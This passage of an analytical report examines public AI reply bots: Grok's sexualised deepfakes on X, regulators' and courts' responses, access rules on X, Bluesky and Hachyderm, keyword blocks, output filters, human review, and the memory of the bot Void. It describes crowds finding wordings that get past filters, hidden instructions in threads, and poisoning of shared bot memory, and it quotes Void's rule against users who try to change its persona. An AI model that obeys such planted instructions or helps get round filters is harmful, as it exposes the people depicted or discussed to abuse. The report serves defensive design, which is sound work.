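A better rule for both cases would depend on how a reply affects the person it concerns, whoever requests it. This would sometimes block requests made for good reasons, such as a revealing edit of the requester's own photograph or a rude cartoon of a politician. People who want to edit their own photographs can use private software and post the result, which is a minor inconvenience. Political satire is harder because public figures have to put up with some mockery, but a cartoonist can mock a minister's policies without showing her undressed.

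### What X restricted, and what still got through

On 28 December @grok posted a sexualised picture of two girls whose ages it later put at 12 to 16. Reports of an apology followed, but Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) pointed out that the bot had written the apology because a user asked for one. xAI itself had said nothing for days. The bot also said that xAI was reviewing the matter, but this did not commit the company to anything.

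X first restricted image generation by @grok on 8 or 9 January, depending on the source, by limiting it to paying subscribers. This greatly reduced the number of images, according to Conger and colleagues. AI Forensics found that verified users had made 22% of the images before the change and almost all of them afterwards. But subscribers could still have the bot undress strangers in images, and those strangers had no more say than before.

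On 14 or 15 January, X announced that nobody could use the @grok account to produce images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis. IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026) reported a narrower promise, to stop the tool from undressing real people where that is illegal.

If X applies its country block by the requester's location, the block doesn't protect a woman in Britain from someone in a country without such a law, even though the picture may still appear under her post. None of the published tests from that month compared countries, so it is unknown whether X applied the rule as promised.

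The restrictions on the account reduced the abuse. AI Forensics found that people in minimal clothing appeared in about half of @grok's images around the new year and in fewer than 10% by 13 and 14 January. The drop came just before X announced the restrictions, so the company had probably already tightened the system. Limiting access to subscribers could also have contributed if paying users wanted different pictures.

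Requesters soon found gaps in the new rule. Conger and colleagues found that @grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. A rule based on particular garments encourages people to ask for others. It also misses other harms. AI Forensics gives the example of a picture that removes a Muslim woman's hijab, which may violate her dignity without meeting any definition of sexual content.

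The early restrictions also did not deal with pictures that were already public. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's sample were still on X, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

The restrictions also left Grok's separate app and website largely unchanged. Both could still produce sexual images in private, and AI Forensics found material there far more explicit than anything @grok had posted. On 8 January the Internet Watch Foundation's *Dark web users cite Grok as tool for making 'criminal imagery'* (2026) reported that the foundation, which works against child sexual abuse online, had found illegal pictures of girls on a hidden forum whose users credited Grok. Private images can be just as harmful once shared, but they don't appear automatically beneath the victim's post or show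 thousands of onlookers how to make more.

Later tests suggest that xAI never fully solved the problem. In June Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026), which added that guides to bypassing the restrictions were circulating openly. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites a Reuters test in which Grok made sexualised images even when testers told it that the people shown had not consented. If that result is typical, missing information about consent does not fully explain the problem.

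Reports from September disagree about how much had changed. Hutchinson's *X continues to host CSAM content* (2026) reported that the Canadian Centre for Child Protection had found Grok still generating banned material. PCWPlus' *Bármit is mond Elon Musk*, a Hungarian article about the same findings, said X had reined Grok in but still couldn't control what users posted. Both could be true if Grok refused requests more often than in January but not always.

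### Who is responsible

X and xAI have consistently put the responsibility on requesters. On 3 January Musk said that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. xAI's terms of service make users responsible for what the model produces for them. In July 2026 the company sued a user it accused of making child sexual abuse material with Grok.

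This position has some merit. Thousands of people chose to degrade strangers, many knowing it was wrong, and the fact that a bot carried out their requests doesn't excuse them. Other tools can make such pictures too. Prosecuting the worst offenders might also deter some of the others, particularly those who assumed nobody would trace their requests.

In November SpaceX, which by then owned xAI, said that people had produced explicit images with Grok Imagine, its image and video generator, by "working aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". Some people did try, and 404 Media reported in January on a Telegram channel devoted to defeating Grok's protections. But AI Forensics found that in December the bot on X complied with requests made in plain words.

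AI Forensics argues that the company could have foreseen the abuse. The evidence is strong, since a news outlet had described the same behaviour seven months before the one-click option appeared. Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) adds that Musk had promoted the trend. The company would struggle to present the practice as an unforeseeable misuse of its product, because its owner had demonstrated a mild version to everyone on the platform.

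Asking @grok for a deepfake also differs from uploading one made elsewhere, because X's sister company makes the picture and posts it under the bot's own name. The operator could therefore refuse before the picture existed, which an ordinary host cannot do. The fall from about half to under 10% in two weeks suggests that refusing was feasible.

Punishing requesters one at a time would be slow in any case, and xAI has made it harder. The company reports AI-generated abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American clearing house for such tips. Harrison Dupré writes that, according to the centre, more than 90% of xAI's referrals were useless because they lacked key information. An operator can't rely on the police to deal with requesters if its reports don't include enough information to find them.

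Requesters and the operator can both be at fault, and both can face legal action. But what the operator does matters more for the woman pictured, because one change to the bot can stop thousands of requests, while a prosecution comes after the damage and usually deals with one person.

### Regulators and courts up to December 2026

Governments reacted within days. France opened an investigation on 2 January, Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok on 12 January, and California's attorney general began an investigation two days later. But by early December neither the British nor the European regulator had decided whether X had broken the law.

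Ofcom, the British regulator, opened its case on 12 January and narrowed it on 14 October to X's duties on illegal content (Ofcom, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). It had also found that some accounts could see pornography without an age check, but X had fixed this fault, which had little to do with Grok. Ofcom had not issued even a provisional finding. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the most serious cases it can ask a court to block a site.

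British law treats a public reply bot more strictly than a private chatbot. According to the law firm Katten, AI-generated material that people share on a social platform counts as user-generated content, so it falls under the same rules as a person's post. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* reported that Ofcom could not investigate the separate Grok service for creating deepfakes. X could therefore reduce its legal exposure by moving image generation out of public threads, although the people in the images might be no safer.

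*Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) reports that new rules in Britain and the United States require platforms to remove intimate deepfakes within 48 hours, while the EU sets no deadline. Removal rules help, especially when a requester refuses to delete a post. But they apply only after publication and often depend on the victim finding and reporting the picture, and her friends and colleagues may see it in the thread during the two days platforms have to remove it.

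Some American states have targeted the tools themselves. A Minnesota law that took effect on 1 August bans apps and websites that let people make nonconsensual sexualised images, with fines of $500,000, as TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026) reported. xAI sued to stop the law, with support from the Justice Department. On 4 September Judge Donovan Frank refused to block it, according to Raw Story's *Elon Musk suffers setback in crusade to take on law* (2026). Some critics of xAI also dislike the law. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) argued that it reaches well beyond the tools it was meant to stop.

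In late November, Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, alleging that it misled consumers about Grok's safety and deliberately weakened its safeguards to attract users. The company denies tolerating such material, and no court has ruled on the claims. Clubic reported that SpaceX put its legal risks from Grok at more than €460 million in the documents for its stock market listing.

Women whose pictures Grok altered have also sued. A federal judge in California let a group of them keep their names secret because their fear of retaliation was reasonable, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*. xAI had wanted the court to name them, which would have exposed them to the same kind of crowd that had targeted them on X. The court later refused to pause their case or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*.

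xAI has also used its terms of service against a woman who sued it. Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On* describes its claim that Ashley St. Clair broke the terms by suing in New York and that the dispute belonged in Texas. Terms of this kind may limit where account holders can sue, even when they complain about something that other people requested. Someone who never had an account has agreed to no such limit.

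The European Commission ordered X in January to preserve its documents about Grok and opened a formal investigation later that month. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, very large platforms must assess and reduce the risks of their services. X has published three annual reports on those risks without assessing Grok in any of them, according to Vergnolle (2026) in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*. One of the reports rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk.

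A separate EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect in the first week of December, while the Commission's case was still open. Vergnolle doubts that adding rules is the best approach when the EU has not yet enforced those that already applied to X.

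## Rules on who may call a bot and where it may reply

Regulators and courts mostly deal with a reply after a bot has posted it. An operator can act earlier by limiting who may call the bot and where it may reply. At least five settings control this, and the operator can change each separately.

In the thread about the bakery's week-old bread, the operator could let anyone tag the bot, or only some accounts, such as subscribers. The bot could reply only when tagged, or join any thread that mentions bread. The person who posted the photograph might be able to keep the bot out of the replies. One requester might get two answers a day or two hundred. The answer could appear in the thread or only on the requester's own screen.

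| Setting | Steering it narrows | Steering it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Only some accounts may call | Instructions, requests for a tone, and use of tools by the people shut out | Evidence, hostile threads and learning, since anyone can still write posts |
| The bot waits for a tag | Very little | All five routes, for anyone who types the bot's name |
| The thread's author can refuse the bot | Instructions, tone and tools in that thread | Evidence and learning, and every route in other threads |
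| Each person gets only a few calls | Repeated attempts at instructions, tools and evidence; learning from heavy users | Tone, and a crowd whose members each call once |
| Only the requester sees the answer | Tone and evidence taken from the bot's own earlier replies | Instructions, planted evidence, learning, and private use of tools |

Requiring users to tag a bot before it replies does little to prevent deliberate steering. Remoteli.io's bot replied to any tweet about remote work, but if it had required a tag, its attackers would only have had to add its handle to their tweets. The rule mainly spares other people unwanted replies.

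Limiting who may call a bot leaves a different gap, because accounts that can't call it can still influence its answers. If only subscribers may call the bot and 200 free accounts repeat a rumour about a collapsed bridge, one subscriber's question is enough to bring those accounts' posts into the answer.

### What three platforms require

X's *Automation rules*, updated in April 2026, forbid outside developers to send automated replies to people who have not asked for them, such as replies triggered by keyword searches. A bot may reply to someone who has clearly invited contact, for instance by mentioning it in a way that suggests they want an answer. It may send only one reply per interaction and must give people an easy way to opt out. Developers also need X's written approval before they start an AI reply bot, which lets X decide whether to allow bots that compete with @grok, such as Perplexity's.

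X's developer guidelines also require an "Automated" label on the profile, a line naming the operator, and a link to an account that a person manages. These requirements help people affected by a bot find someone to complain to, but they don't change what a crowd can make the bot write.

X can punish a developer who breaks these rules by hiding the bot's posts from search, suspending the account or cutting off access to its API, the interface through which outside software reads and writes posts. Since 23 February 2026 it has also enforced part of the policy automatically. Cubbins (2026) reported that the API now blocks a reply unless the author of the original post has mentioned the bot or quoted one of its posts. Customers on the expensive Enterprise plan and apps that X classes as public utilities are exempt. X aimed the change at accounts that post masses of poor replies to get more views,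 which Roboin's *X cracks down on engagement-farming AI slop with API reply limits* (2026) calls engagement farmers.

X presumably uses "original post" to mean the post that the bot is answering. On that reading, a stranger who tags a bot beneath someone else's photograph has invited it, and the person who posted the photograph has no say. If X meant the post that opened the thread, whoever wrote that post could veto most outside bots, and a developer could hardly build another @grok, because most people who call @grok do so beneath somebody else's post.

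X has also changed its prices to favour replies to people who call a bot. According to X's *変更履歴*, the Japanese version of its log of API changes, an automated post has cost $0.015 since 20 April 2026, or $0.20 if it contains a link, while a reply to someone who called the bot costs $0.01. At $0.01 each, Tay's 96,000 tweets would have cost $960. X also removed automated quoting from its self-service plans, so developers on those plans can't get round the reply limit by quoting strangers instead.

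Bluesky, a smaller network similar to X, relies more on developers' cooperation. Its guide for developers, *Bots*, asks that bots interact only with people who have tagged them and warns that other bots may be taken for spam. Bluesky's general guidelines are stricter as written, since they count automated replies as spam with no stated exception for bots that people have called.

Guidance of this kind did not stop a wave of uninvited bots on Bluesky in December 2024. They replied to posts with polite disagreement, apparently to draw people into arguments. In *A polite disagreement bot ring is flooding Bluesky*, Willison could not see what the bots' owners gained, since Bluesky offered no way to earn money from a following. He relayed one theory that somebody was testing software to rent out.

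The sample code available to Bluesky developers is more protective than the guidance. *Build an Agent*, a tutorial from AT Protocol, the system Bluesky runs on, recommends labelling the account as a bot and includes code for an AI fortune teller. The program checks for new mentions once a minute and gives the model only the text of the post that tagged it. Insults, false claims and hidden instructions elsewhere in the thread never reach the model, so they can't steer it. But such a bot couldn't answer "is this true?" about another post, because it wouldn't have read that post.

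The code also shows why an operator has to program a limit on replies. It never marks a mention as read, so the fortune teller would apparently answer the same person every minute until its owner opened the notifications.

Hachyderm, a server on the network Mastodon, has the strictest rules of the three. Its *Bot and Post Automation* allows bots to respond only to posts that include their name, and forbids what it calls a "doom spiral". Replies in a thread automatically tag the accounts already in it, so a careless bot that is called once could reply to everyone who posts there afterwards.

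Hachyderm also requires consent before a bot uses people's data, even if the data is public. If applied strictly, this rule would stop a bot from reading a thread unless everyone in it had agreed. That would narrow tone and evidence more than any access setting and make a fact-checking bot almost useless. The administrators can remove a bot from their own server but can only block one that runs on another server.

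X, Bluesky and Hachyderm all treat the requester's tag as permission for a bot to reply, even when the reply is about someone else who has not given permission.

### Letting the thread's author refuse

Authors already have some indirect control over who can call a bot under their posts. By October 2023, people on X could limit replies to accounts they followed, people they had mentioned, or verified users (Morris, 2023, *Twitter/X will now let you restrict replies to verified accounts*). Someone who can't reply to a post can't tag a bot beneath it, but they could still quote the post and tag the bot there. Bluesky lets authors switch off quoting as well, because harassers had used quotes to take posts out of context (Bluesky, *Building Healthier Social Media*).

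With these controls, an author can't shut out the bot without also shutting out people. A switch that applied only to bots would have helped the girl who asked @grok to show her as a ballerina. She could have gotten her own edit and then stopped the men who followed from using the bot to edit her picture.

The same switch would help people who spread falsehoods. Someone who posts an invented story about a bakery could turn the bot off and leave readers without a check. The best compromise is probably to let authors stop the bot from editing their pictures but not from answering questions about their claims. That would still protect only the person who uploaded a photograph, who may not be the person in it.

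### X's campaign of July 2026

The February limit did not end automated replies. In July, Nikita Bier, X's head of product, announced that the company had removed 42,000 accounts that used chatbots to reply to people (The News International, *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users*, 2026). Many of these accounts presumably used software that operates the website as a person would, since the API should have blocked their replies. X bans such software, and using it can lead to permanent suspension.

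Bier said that most of them had posted generic commentary on AI to build a following and attract paid promotion from technology companies. He described one spammer who had changed methods 40 times in six months, according to Search Engine Journal's *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time*. X said it now needed 12 to 18 hours to block a new method. If it had blocked all 40 that quickly, the spammer would still have had 20 to 30 days of posting.

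Some spammers had used Grok to write their replies, until X blocked that too. Bier also said that using AI to engage with people "without a human in the loop" ran against X's mission. Taken literally, that would rule out @grok, but people call @grok and know it is a bot, whereas most of the removed accounts seem to have approached strangers.

The campaign may still make @grok harder to steer, because automated replies become part of the threads and search results it reads. Removing 42,000 accounts reduces false agreement, but it doesn't stop real people from all repeating the same rumour.

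Bot enforcement also affected ordinary users. In March a faulty spam filter wrongly flagged a group of accounts for about 12 hours, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). In May some very active users complained that X had blocked them as automated. One user whom X flagged by mistake in July got the account back about 12 hours after requesting a review. A platform that detects bots by their behaviour will make such mistakes, and checking for a tag before a reply is posted avoids most of them.

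### Who has been able to call @grok

Indicator reported that "is this true?" was the most common message people sent Grok in the six months after xAI brought it into X's threads in March 2025. According to Mei and colleagues, the account opened to all X users in early August 2025, with tighter limits for those who did not pay. xAI never disclosed the limits, and it is unclear how many people it had shut out before then. The company's 10 August announcement, quoted by Dataconomy (2025), offered free users the Grok 4 model, which is separate from permission to tag the account.

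X restricted Grok's public replies to paying users on Thursday 12 March 2026, according to Pluboard's *X puts ‘Ask Grok’ AI replies behind paywall for premium users* (2026). *The function to ask questions to the aGrok chatbot in X* (Hüseynzadə, 2026) gives the subscription price as $8 or $40 a month. The change in effect limited free users to private answers, which they could still get in Grok's own tab on X or on its website, according to GameRevolution's *X Restricts Access To ‘Ask Grok’ to Premium Users*.

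The company gave no detailed reason. Landymore, in *Elon Musk Just Made a Small Change That Speaks Volumes*, suggested that Musk might be trying to restrain a bot that had caused a series of scandals, or to save money before a public share sale by SpaceX, which had recently bought xAI. Musk's new focus on AI for software development might also have led the company to end free replies.

If the March reports were right that the rule applied at all times, X later relaxed it. Wack and Warren wrote that by October 2026, @grok limited its replies to Premium subscribers only when demand was high. This timing suggests a shortage of computing power more than a worry about abuse. Godwin (2026) wrote in *SpaceXAI's Grok* that free access to Grok in general was still "pretty limited" that month.

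Demand probably peaks during wars, attacks and other breaking news, when the bot's answers are least reliable. Limiting the bot to subscribers might reduce the errors in circulation by reducing replies at those times, but it also lets subscribers decide which posts the bot checks. If the baker's accuser subscribes and she doesn't, he can have the bot comment on her bread, but she can't ask it anything in return.

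### What payment changes

Payment could make requesters more accountable. A card payment can help the platform identify the person behind an account, and someone who loses a paid account loses money. Spare accounts also become expensive, since asking the same question from 50 of them would cost $400 a month at the cheaper rate instead of nothing.

The best evidence comes from January 2026, when xAI limited @grok's image tools to subscribers. A news report carried by LexisNexis (2026) described a noticeable fall in explicit deepfakes. But Gold reported in *After 'digital undressing' criticism, Elon Musk's Grok limits some image generation* that an "edit image" button on X still worked for everyone, so some requests may have moved there.

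Verified users, who mostly pay, had made only 22% of @grok's images before the limit, so shutting out everyone else would have cut the total by 78% even if subscribers behaved as before. The fall in numbers therefore doesn't show that anyone behaved better. To find out whether payment improves conduct, X would have to compare the share of paying accounts' requests that were abusive with the share for free accounts while both could use the tools, which it has the records to do.

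Payment also creates accountability only if the operator acts on what it knows about the user. If the bot alters a woman's picture, the requester's billing address helps her only if X uses it to stop the requester or gives it to the police. On the available evidence, payment mainly reduces the number of requests. This helps somewhat when abuse spreads by imitation, but it also reduces harmless requests, such as questions about what a basis point is.

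An operator could get some of the benefit of charging by instead requiring accounts to be at least six months old. Most requesters have long-established accounts, so the rule would inconvenience few of them, and it would keep out accounts opened just to call the bot. Determined people could still buy old accounts.

Limits on how often one person may call a bot have a similar weakness. They would stop someone from repeatedly asking about the Tel Aviv airport video until the bot gave the answer that person wanted. But they would have done much less against the requests to undress strangers, because the accounts in Bouchaud's sample asked for an average of only about two images each.

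A limit on replies to each post would work better against a crowd. @grok's replies beneath the airport video contradicted one another. If it had answered once and sent later requesters to that answer, people could not have picked the one they liked from hundreds. The single answer might have been wrong, as many of the early ones were, but the operator would have had only one reply to correct. For photographs, the equivalent would be a very low limit on the total number of edits that strangers can request to one picture.

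### Bots that nobody calls, and answers that nobody else sees

Weibo, the Chinese social network, runs a bot called Comment Robert that comments on people's posts without being tagged. X's current rules would not let an outside developer run such a bot. When Comment Robert comments uninvited, no user has chosen the target, framed the question or demanded a cruder joke.

The person who wrote the post still influences the bot's comment through what the post says. Someone who wants an outrageous remark can write bait, but they can't be sure the bot will take it, and they can't easily try again. They can still try to steer the bot with the post's tone or with instructions buried in it, but they are less likely to succeed. If the bot draws on other posts for its facts, a crowd can also mislead it through those posts.

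Bot replies can harm authors who wanted no comment. Someone who writes about a parent's death may get a joke from a bot in front of their friends. On X, a person requests the reply, and the author can at least blame or block that person. When a bot replies uninvited, its operator has chosen whom to reply to and when, so the operator has less excuse for the result.

Meta AI is a private assistant on Instagram. Meta has also been testing a Meta AI account on Threads in five countries. People tag it in a reply, as they do with @grok, and everyone who opens the thread can read the answer. Meta's record with the private assistant is a poor guide to what the Threads account will face, because a crowd can't watch, copy or try to outdo private conversations.

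X offers both public and private answers about the same post. Mei and colleagues describe a button on each post that opens a chat about it on the user's own screen. Someone who only wants to know whether the bread in the baker's photograph is old can ask there. The answer may still be wrong, because the chat can draw on the same misleading posts, and an instruction hidden in the post can still reach the model. But the answer doesn't appear beneath the photograph, and other bots such as Bankrbot can't read it as a command.

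An operator could make the bot's answers private by default and add a button that lets the requester publish one under their own name. The requester would then see each answer before anyone else and be responsible for any they published. People could still post screenshots, as they do now with private chatbots, but they would be responsible for those too. This design would remove much of the appeal of using the bot to humiliate someone.

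It would also remove some useful corrections. After a Community Note appeared beneath the airport video, @grok repeatedly replied in public that the footage was not authentic. If those replies had been private, most requesters would probably have kept them to themselves, especially those who had hoped the video was real.

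## Checks on what the bot says and remembers

After a bot accepts a request, its operator can still bar certain subjects, check each reply before it goes out, put people in charge of the bot, and limit what it remembers. These controls can restrain any requester, including a subscriber allowed by the access rules.

### Blocked topics

A bot with blocked topics refuses to discuss them, whatever people want to say. In the simplest design, software searches each message for listed words and sends a prepared refusal if it finds one. This is cheap and quick to set up because the operator doesn't need a model that can tell an insult from a sincere question.

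Microsoft blocked Zo, the chatbot that succeeded Tay, from discussing certain topics. Bloomberg's *Microsoft's New Chatbot Zo Won't Talk Politics or Racism* reported that Zo appeared on the messaging app Kik nine months after Microsoft shut down Tay. Zo wouldn't discuss Brexit or Black Lives Matter. When someone asked whether Hillary Clinton was a crook, it replied that people weren't supposed to discuss politics casually.

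The blocks also shut out harmless remarks. Quartz's *Microsoft’s politically correct chatbot is even worse than its racist one* describes a writer's conversations with Zo over more than a year, up to July 2018. When the writer typed "I get bullied sometimes", Zo replied sympathetically and asked what had happened. When the writer added "for being Muslim", Zo said it had no interest in chatting about religion. Only those three words had changed, so they almost certainly triggered the refusal. Zo also brushed off a remark that a song had "played at my bar mitzvah" but gave a friendly reply to a mention of church on Sunday.

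Quartz noted that most of the blocked subjects matched what trolls had fed Tay. Other people's abuse of Jewish and Muslim communities therefore kept Zo from talking with teenagers in those communities about ordinary parts of their lives. Microsoft defended its "checks and balances to protect her from exploitation" and softened some of the refusals after Quartz inquired, but it declined to explain why "bar mitzvah" triggered a refusal.

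Microsoft's caution was understandable, because even people can find it hard to judge the difference between "We're all Jews here" and "They're all Jews here", and the software of the time was much worse at it. Even with the blocks, BuzzFeed News got Zo to call the Qur'an "very violent" and to comment on Osama bin Laden's death, according to Entrepreneur's *Microsoft's 'Zo' Chatbot Picked Up Some Offensive Habits*. Microsoft said it had corrected the errors. A word list can fail this way if people describe a subject without naming it, or if the bot raises the subject itself.

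On a public thread, people could also use the blocks to silence a bot. Suppose the man who accuses the baker of selling week-old bread adds a politician's name to his post. If the software checks the whole thread for blocked words, the bot will refuse to examine his accusation. But if it checks only the requester's words, anyone can get past the block by asking "is this true?" under a political claim. A ban on politics would also rule out more than a third of what people ask @grok.

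Automat, a company that made chatbots for businesses, tried to judge people's intentions instead. It used "troll models" to separate customers with strongly worded complaints from people who swore at the bot for no reason, and answered the second group with a stern-faced emoji. Its chief executive told Quartz that this worked really well, though he was describing his own product. The method at least lets an angry customer mention any subject.

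### Filters that read the reply

An output filter, like the one xAI seemed to promise for Grok in July 2025, checks the reply itself, so it can catch an offensive answer to an innocent question. If the reply fails, the software can drop it, replace it or have the model generate another.

Neuro-sama, an AI character on the live video site Twitch, shows what a filter can miss. Vedal, a pseudonymous British programmer, runs the character, which appears as an animated girl, plays games, and answers viewers' typed messages aloud to an audience of thousands. On 28 December 2022, nine days after it began talking to audiences, it answered a viewer's question about the Holocaust with "I'm not sure if I believe it."

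In Kotaku's *AI-Controlled VTuber Streams Games On Twitch, Denies Holocaust* (2023), Vedal said that he had strengthened the filters since the first few streams, chose the training data by hand, and had a team checking everything the character said. He also said that the character would no longer talk about the Holocaust at all, a topic he had blocked in the filter.

Twitch suspended the channel for two weeks on 11 January 2023, after that interview, for "hateful conduct". Vedal said he wasn't sure what the offence was, in a message printed in Kotaku's *AI VTuber Banned for Hateful Conduct Now Undistinguishable From Real Twitch Stars* (2023). Anime News Network (2023) noted that Twitch's rules forbid denying the Holocaust, which makes the December remark the most likely cause. If so, the suspension is weak evidence about the stronger filters, because Twitch was punishing a remark the character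 made before Vedal described those filters.

Neuro-sama's reply was harmful because of the question it answered. Its seven words include nothing offensive and would be a good answer to a question about ghosts, so a filter that checked only the reply would find nothing to block.

An even shorter reply can do more damage. Suppose someone posts that a waiter steals from the till, a requester asks the bot whether that's right, and the bot answers "Yes." To readers, the bot has publicly accused a man of theft when he may have done nothing. The bot uses the same word in thousands of harmless replies, so the operator can't ban it, and no amount of training on offensive language will enable a filter to detect the accusation in it.

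The obvious remedy is to give the filter the thread as well as the reply. This takes more computing and makes the bot slower. It also lets strangers try to mislead the filter through their posts, for instance by writing that the waiter has already confessed. The filter will also sometimes block a good reply because of the posts around it, for example when the bot answers "yes" to someone who asks whether a racist post breaks the platform's rules.

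An operator could instead require the bot to answer in full sentences. The filter could then check the accusation in a reply such as "Yes, he stole from the till." Replies would be longer and clumsier, and any bad one that got through would state the accusation more plainly. These drawbacks seem worth accepting for a bot that rules on claims about people, because longer replies also show readers more clearly what the bot has endorsed.

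Neuro-sama returned on 25 January 2023. When its filter blocks a line, viewers hear the word "filtered" instead. This is more open than silently substituting a bland answer, but it lets anyone probing the filter know exactly which attempts failed.

### How many harmful replies get through

Even an accurate filter lets some harm through when a bot posts a great deal. Suppose a bot posts one million replies a day, somewhat more than @grok seems to have posted in late August 2025. If 0.1% of the replies it writes are harmful, and its filter misses 1 in 100 of those, the number that get through each day is:

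1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 10

The filter will also block harmless replies by mistake. If it blocks 1% of the other 999,000, that is 9,990 a day. It would also block 990 harmful replies, so about 91% of everything it blocked would be harmless. A more lenient filter would make fewer of these mistakes, but it would let more than ten harmful replies through.

The estimate of ten a day depends on the filter missing the same share of harmful replies whatever people ask. That may be roughly true when requesters don't know or care about the filter, but not when a crowd looks for wordings that get past it. If people try 300 different wordings and each has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.

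Other people can then copy the successful request, as they did when @grok edited strangers' photographs. Suppose that 2,000 people do so the same day and the wording works 80% of the time. They get 1,600 harmful replies past the filter, in addition to the usual ten. The filter's overall miss rate is now:

(mH + sN) / (H + N)

*H* is the usual number of harmful replies, and *m* is the share of them that the filter normally misses. *N* is the number of copied attempts, and *s* is the share of those that succeed. If *H* is 1,000, *m* is 1%, *N* is 2,000 and *s* is 80%, the filter misses 1,610 out of 3,000, or about 54%. The miss rate has risen from 1% because people have changed what they send, even though the operator hasn't changed the filter.

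Halving the normal miss rate would prevent five harmful replies a day, while noticing the copied wording within an hour and blocking it would prevent more than 1,500, if the attempts were spread evenly over the day. Noticing sudden runs of similar requests therefore matters more against a crowd than improving the filter's score on a fixed test. The crowd will look for another wording afterwards, so somebody has to keep watching.

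### People in charge

Human reviewers can understand a joke, a coded insult or a bare "yes" that a filter would let through. They can approve replies before the bot posts them, watch as it talks, or remove replies later. Only approval in advance can stop a bad reply before anyone sees it, but it is too slow and expensive for a large bot. Reading a million replies at five seconds each would take about 1,389 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 174 people.

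Reviewing only the replies that the filter stops takes much less work. In the example above, 12 people could review all 10,980 stopped replies each day at 30 seconds each, which allows time to read the thread, and release most of the harmless ones. But they would never see the ten harmful replies that the filter missed. To find those, the operator needs complaints from readers or a random sample of the bot's posts.

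Neuro-sama has human moderators and a developer who often appears beside it on the stream. These arrangements have let it keep a very large audience, but they haven't made it predictable. The Annenberg School for Communication's *What Makes an AI Livestreamer Seem Real?* calls it the third most-subscribed streamer on Twitch. In *Beyond a Conventional Chatbot*, Hu and Freeman (2026) analysed 1,891 comments that viewers left on a fan channel's clips between January 2023 and April 2025, and in 14.22% of them viewers discussed failures to control what the character said or did.

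That figure is a share of comments, so it doesn't measure how often the controls failed. Fans had picked the clips, probably because something surprising happened in them. Some viewers wrote that the character got round even fixed rules and that Vedal couldn't explain why, but they were outsiders guessing at how his software worked. Their comments are better evidence about the drawbacks of supervision. Viewers noticed that Vedal was sometimes too busy managing the character to talk with it, and Hu and Freeman point out that frequent intervention interrupts the conversations people came to watch.

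The developer also has a reason not to supervise too strictly. Ye et al. (2025) list keeping a character stable "without losing unpredictability" among the design problems for AI streamers, and 90% of the viewers they surveyed said the chaotic streams were an important reason for watching. A reviewer whose income depends on surprising remarks has a second or two to decide whether a remark goes too far. Operators of reply bots face a milder version of this conflict if people share the bot's rudest answers most.

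Human review is probably more useful for checking what a bot learns than what it says, because nobody is waiting for that decision. The chatbot company Pandorabots lets its bots remember details within one conversation, but a person must approve anything a bot will keep and use with everyone. Its chief executive told Quartz that users of 4chan had organised several attempts to corrupt its chatbot Mitsuku and failed each time. This is the company's own account, but the explanation is convincing, because trolls who got Mitsuku to say something foolish to them still couldn't make it repeat that to others without a reviewer's approval.

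### What the bot remembers

Reply bots increasingly keep notes, which can let one person influence a bot's conversations with others. Software saves some text and later adds it to the context, where the model reads it along with the new posts. This doesn't retrain the model, though Tay may have been retrained.

Void is an AI agent that talks with strangers on Bluesky and X and keeps notes about them. Cameron Pfiffer built it with software from Letta, the company where he works, and *AI Agents on (in?) the Atmosphere* (2026) lists it among the notable agents on Bluesky. The project's public code page, *void*, describes three memory stores. Core memory, which is always in the context, holds Void's personality, a summary of the mood on the network and brief notes about people. The other two, a record of past conversations and an archive of longer reflections, enter the context only when Void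 searches them.

Void also has a separate note for each person it talks to. According to *Void's Memory System Analysis*, the software attaches a person's note when a conversation with them begins and detaches it afterwards. This limits what a hostile stranger can do, as long as the bot puts the right things in the right note.

| Type of memory | Where a stranger's post can have an effect | Replies affected in the example |
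|---|---|---|
| None | Replies written with the post itself in the context | 1 |
| One note per person | Later replies to that person | Up to 14 |
| Shared notes | Later replies to anyone, until somebody deletes the note | Up to 7,000 |

Suppose a bot writes 1,000 replies a day, and one person, who talks to it twice a day, gives it a false claim that goes unnoticed for a week. If the claim is saved in a shared note, it will be in the context for 7,000 replies, compared with 14 for a personal note. The model may ignore the claim in many of those replies, but the shared note gives it 500 times as many chances to repeat the claim.

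A bot with no memory isn't completely safe either, because it may search public posts, including its own. A bot that keeps separate notes on each user also needs a rule about whose words go into them. If user B tells the bot that user C is a thief and the bot saves this in C's note, B has influenced how the bot will treat C. It would be safer to save the accusation in B's note, or not to save accusations at all.

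Pfiffer has published Void's memory, which shows who could change it. *Update void*, a copy from about August 2025, lists him as the administrator. Void must follow tasks he sets directly, and must not respond when anybody else asks it to change its persona. The persona notes also include a warning that users regularly try to modify its personality. When one person on X asked for administrator privileges and offered to set Void free, Void recorded this in its note on that person as an attempt to alter how it operates.

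But other people had changed Void's instructions without touching its persona. A shared note called "operational protocols" lists rules Void must follow, and several of them came from accounts other than Pfiffer's. The owner of another bot had told Void to stop work on a joint project until further notice, and to leave conversations that had turned into empty agreement. Another user had told it to watch for anyone replacing its language model with Grok and alert Pfiffer.

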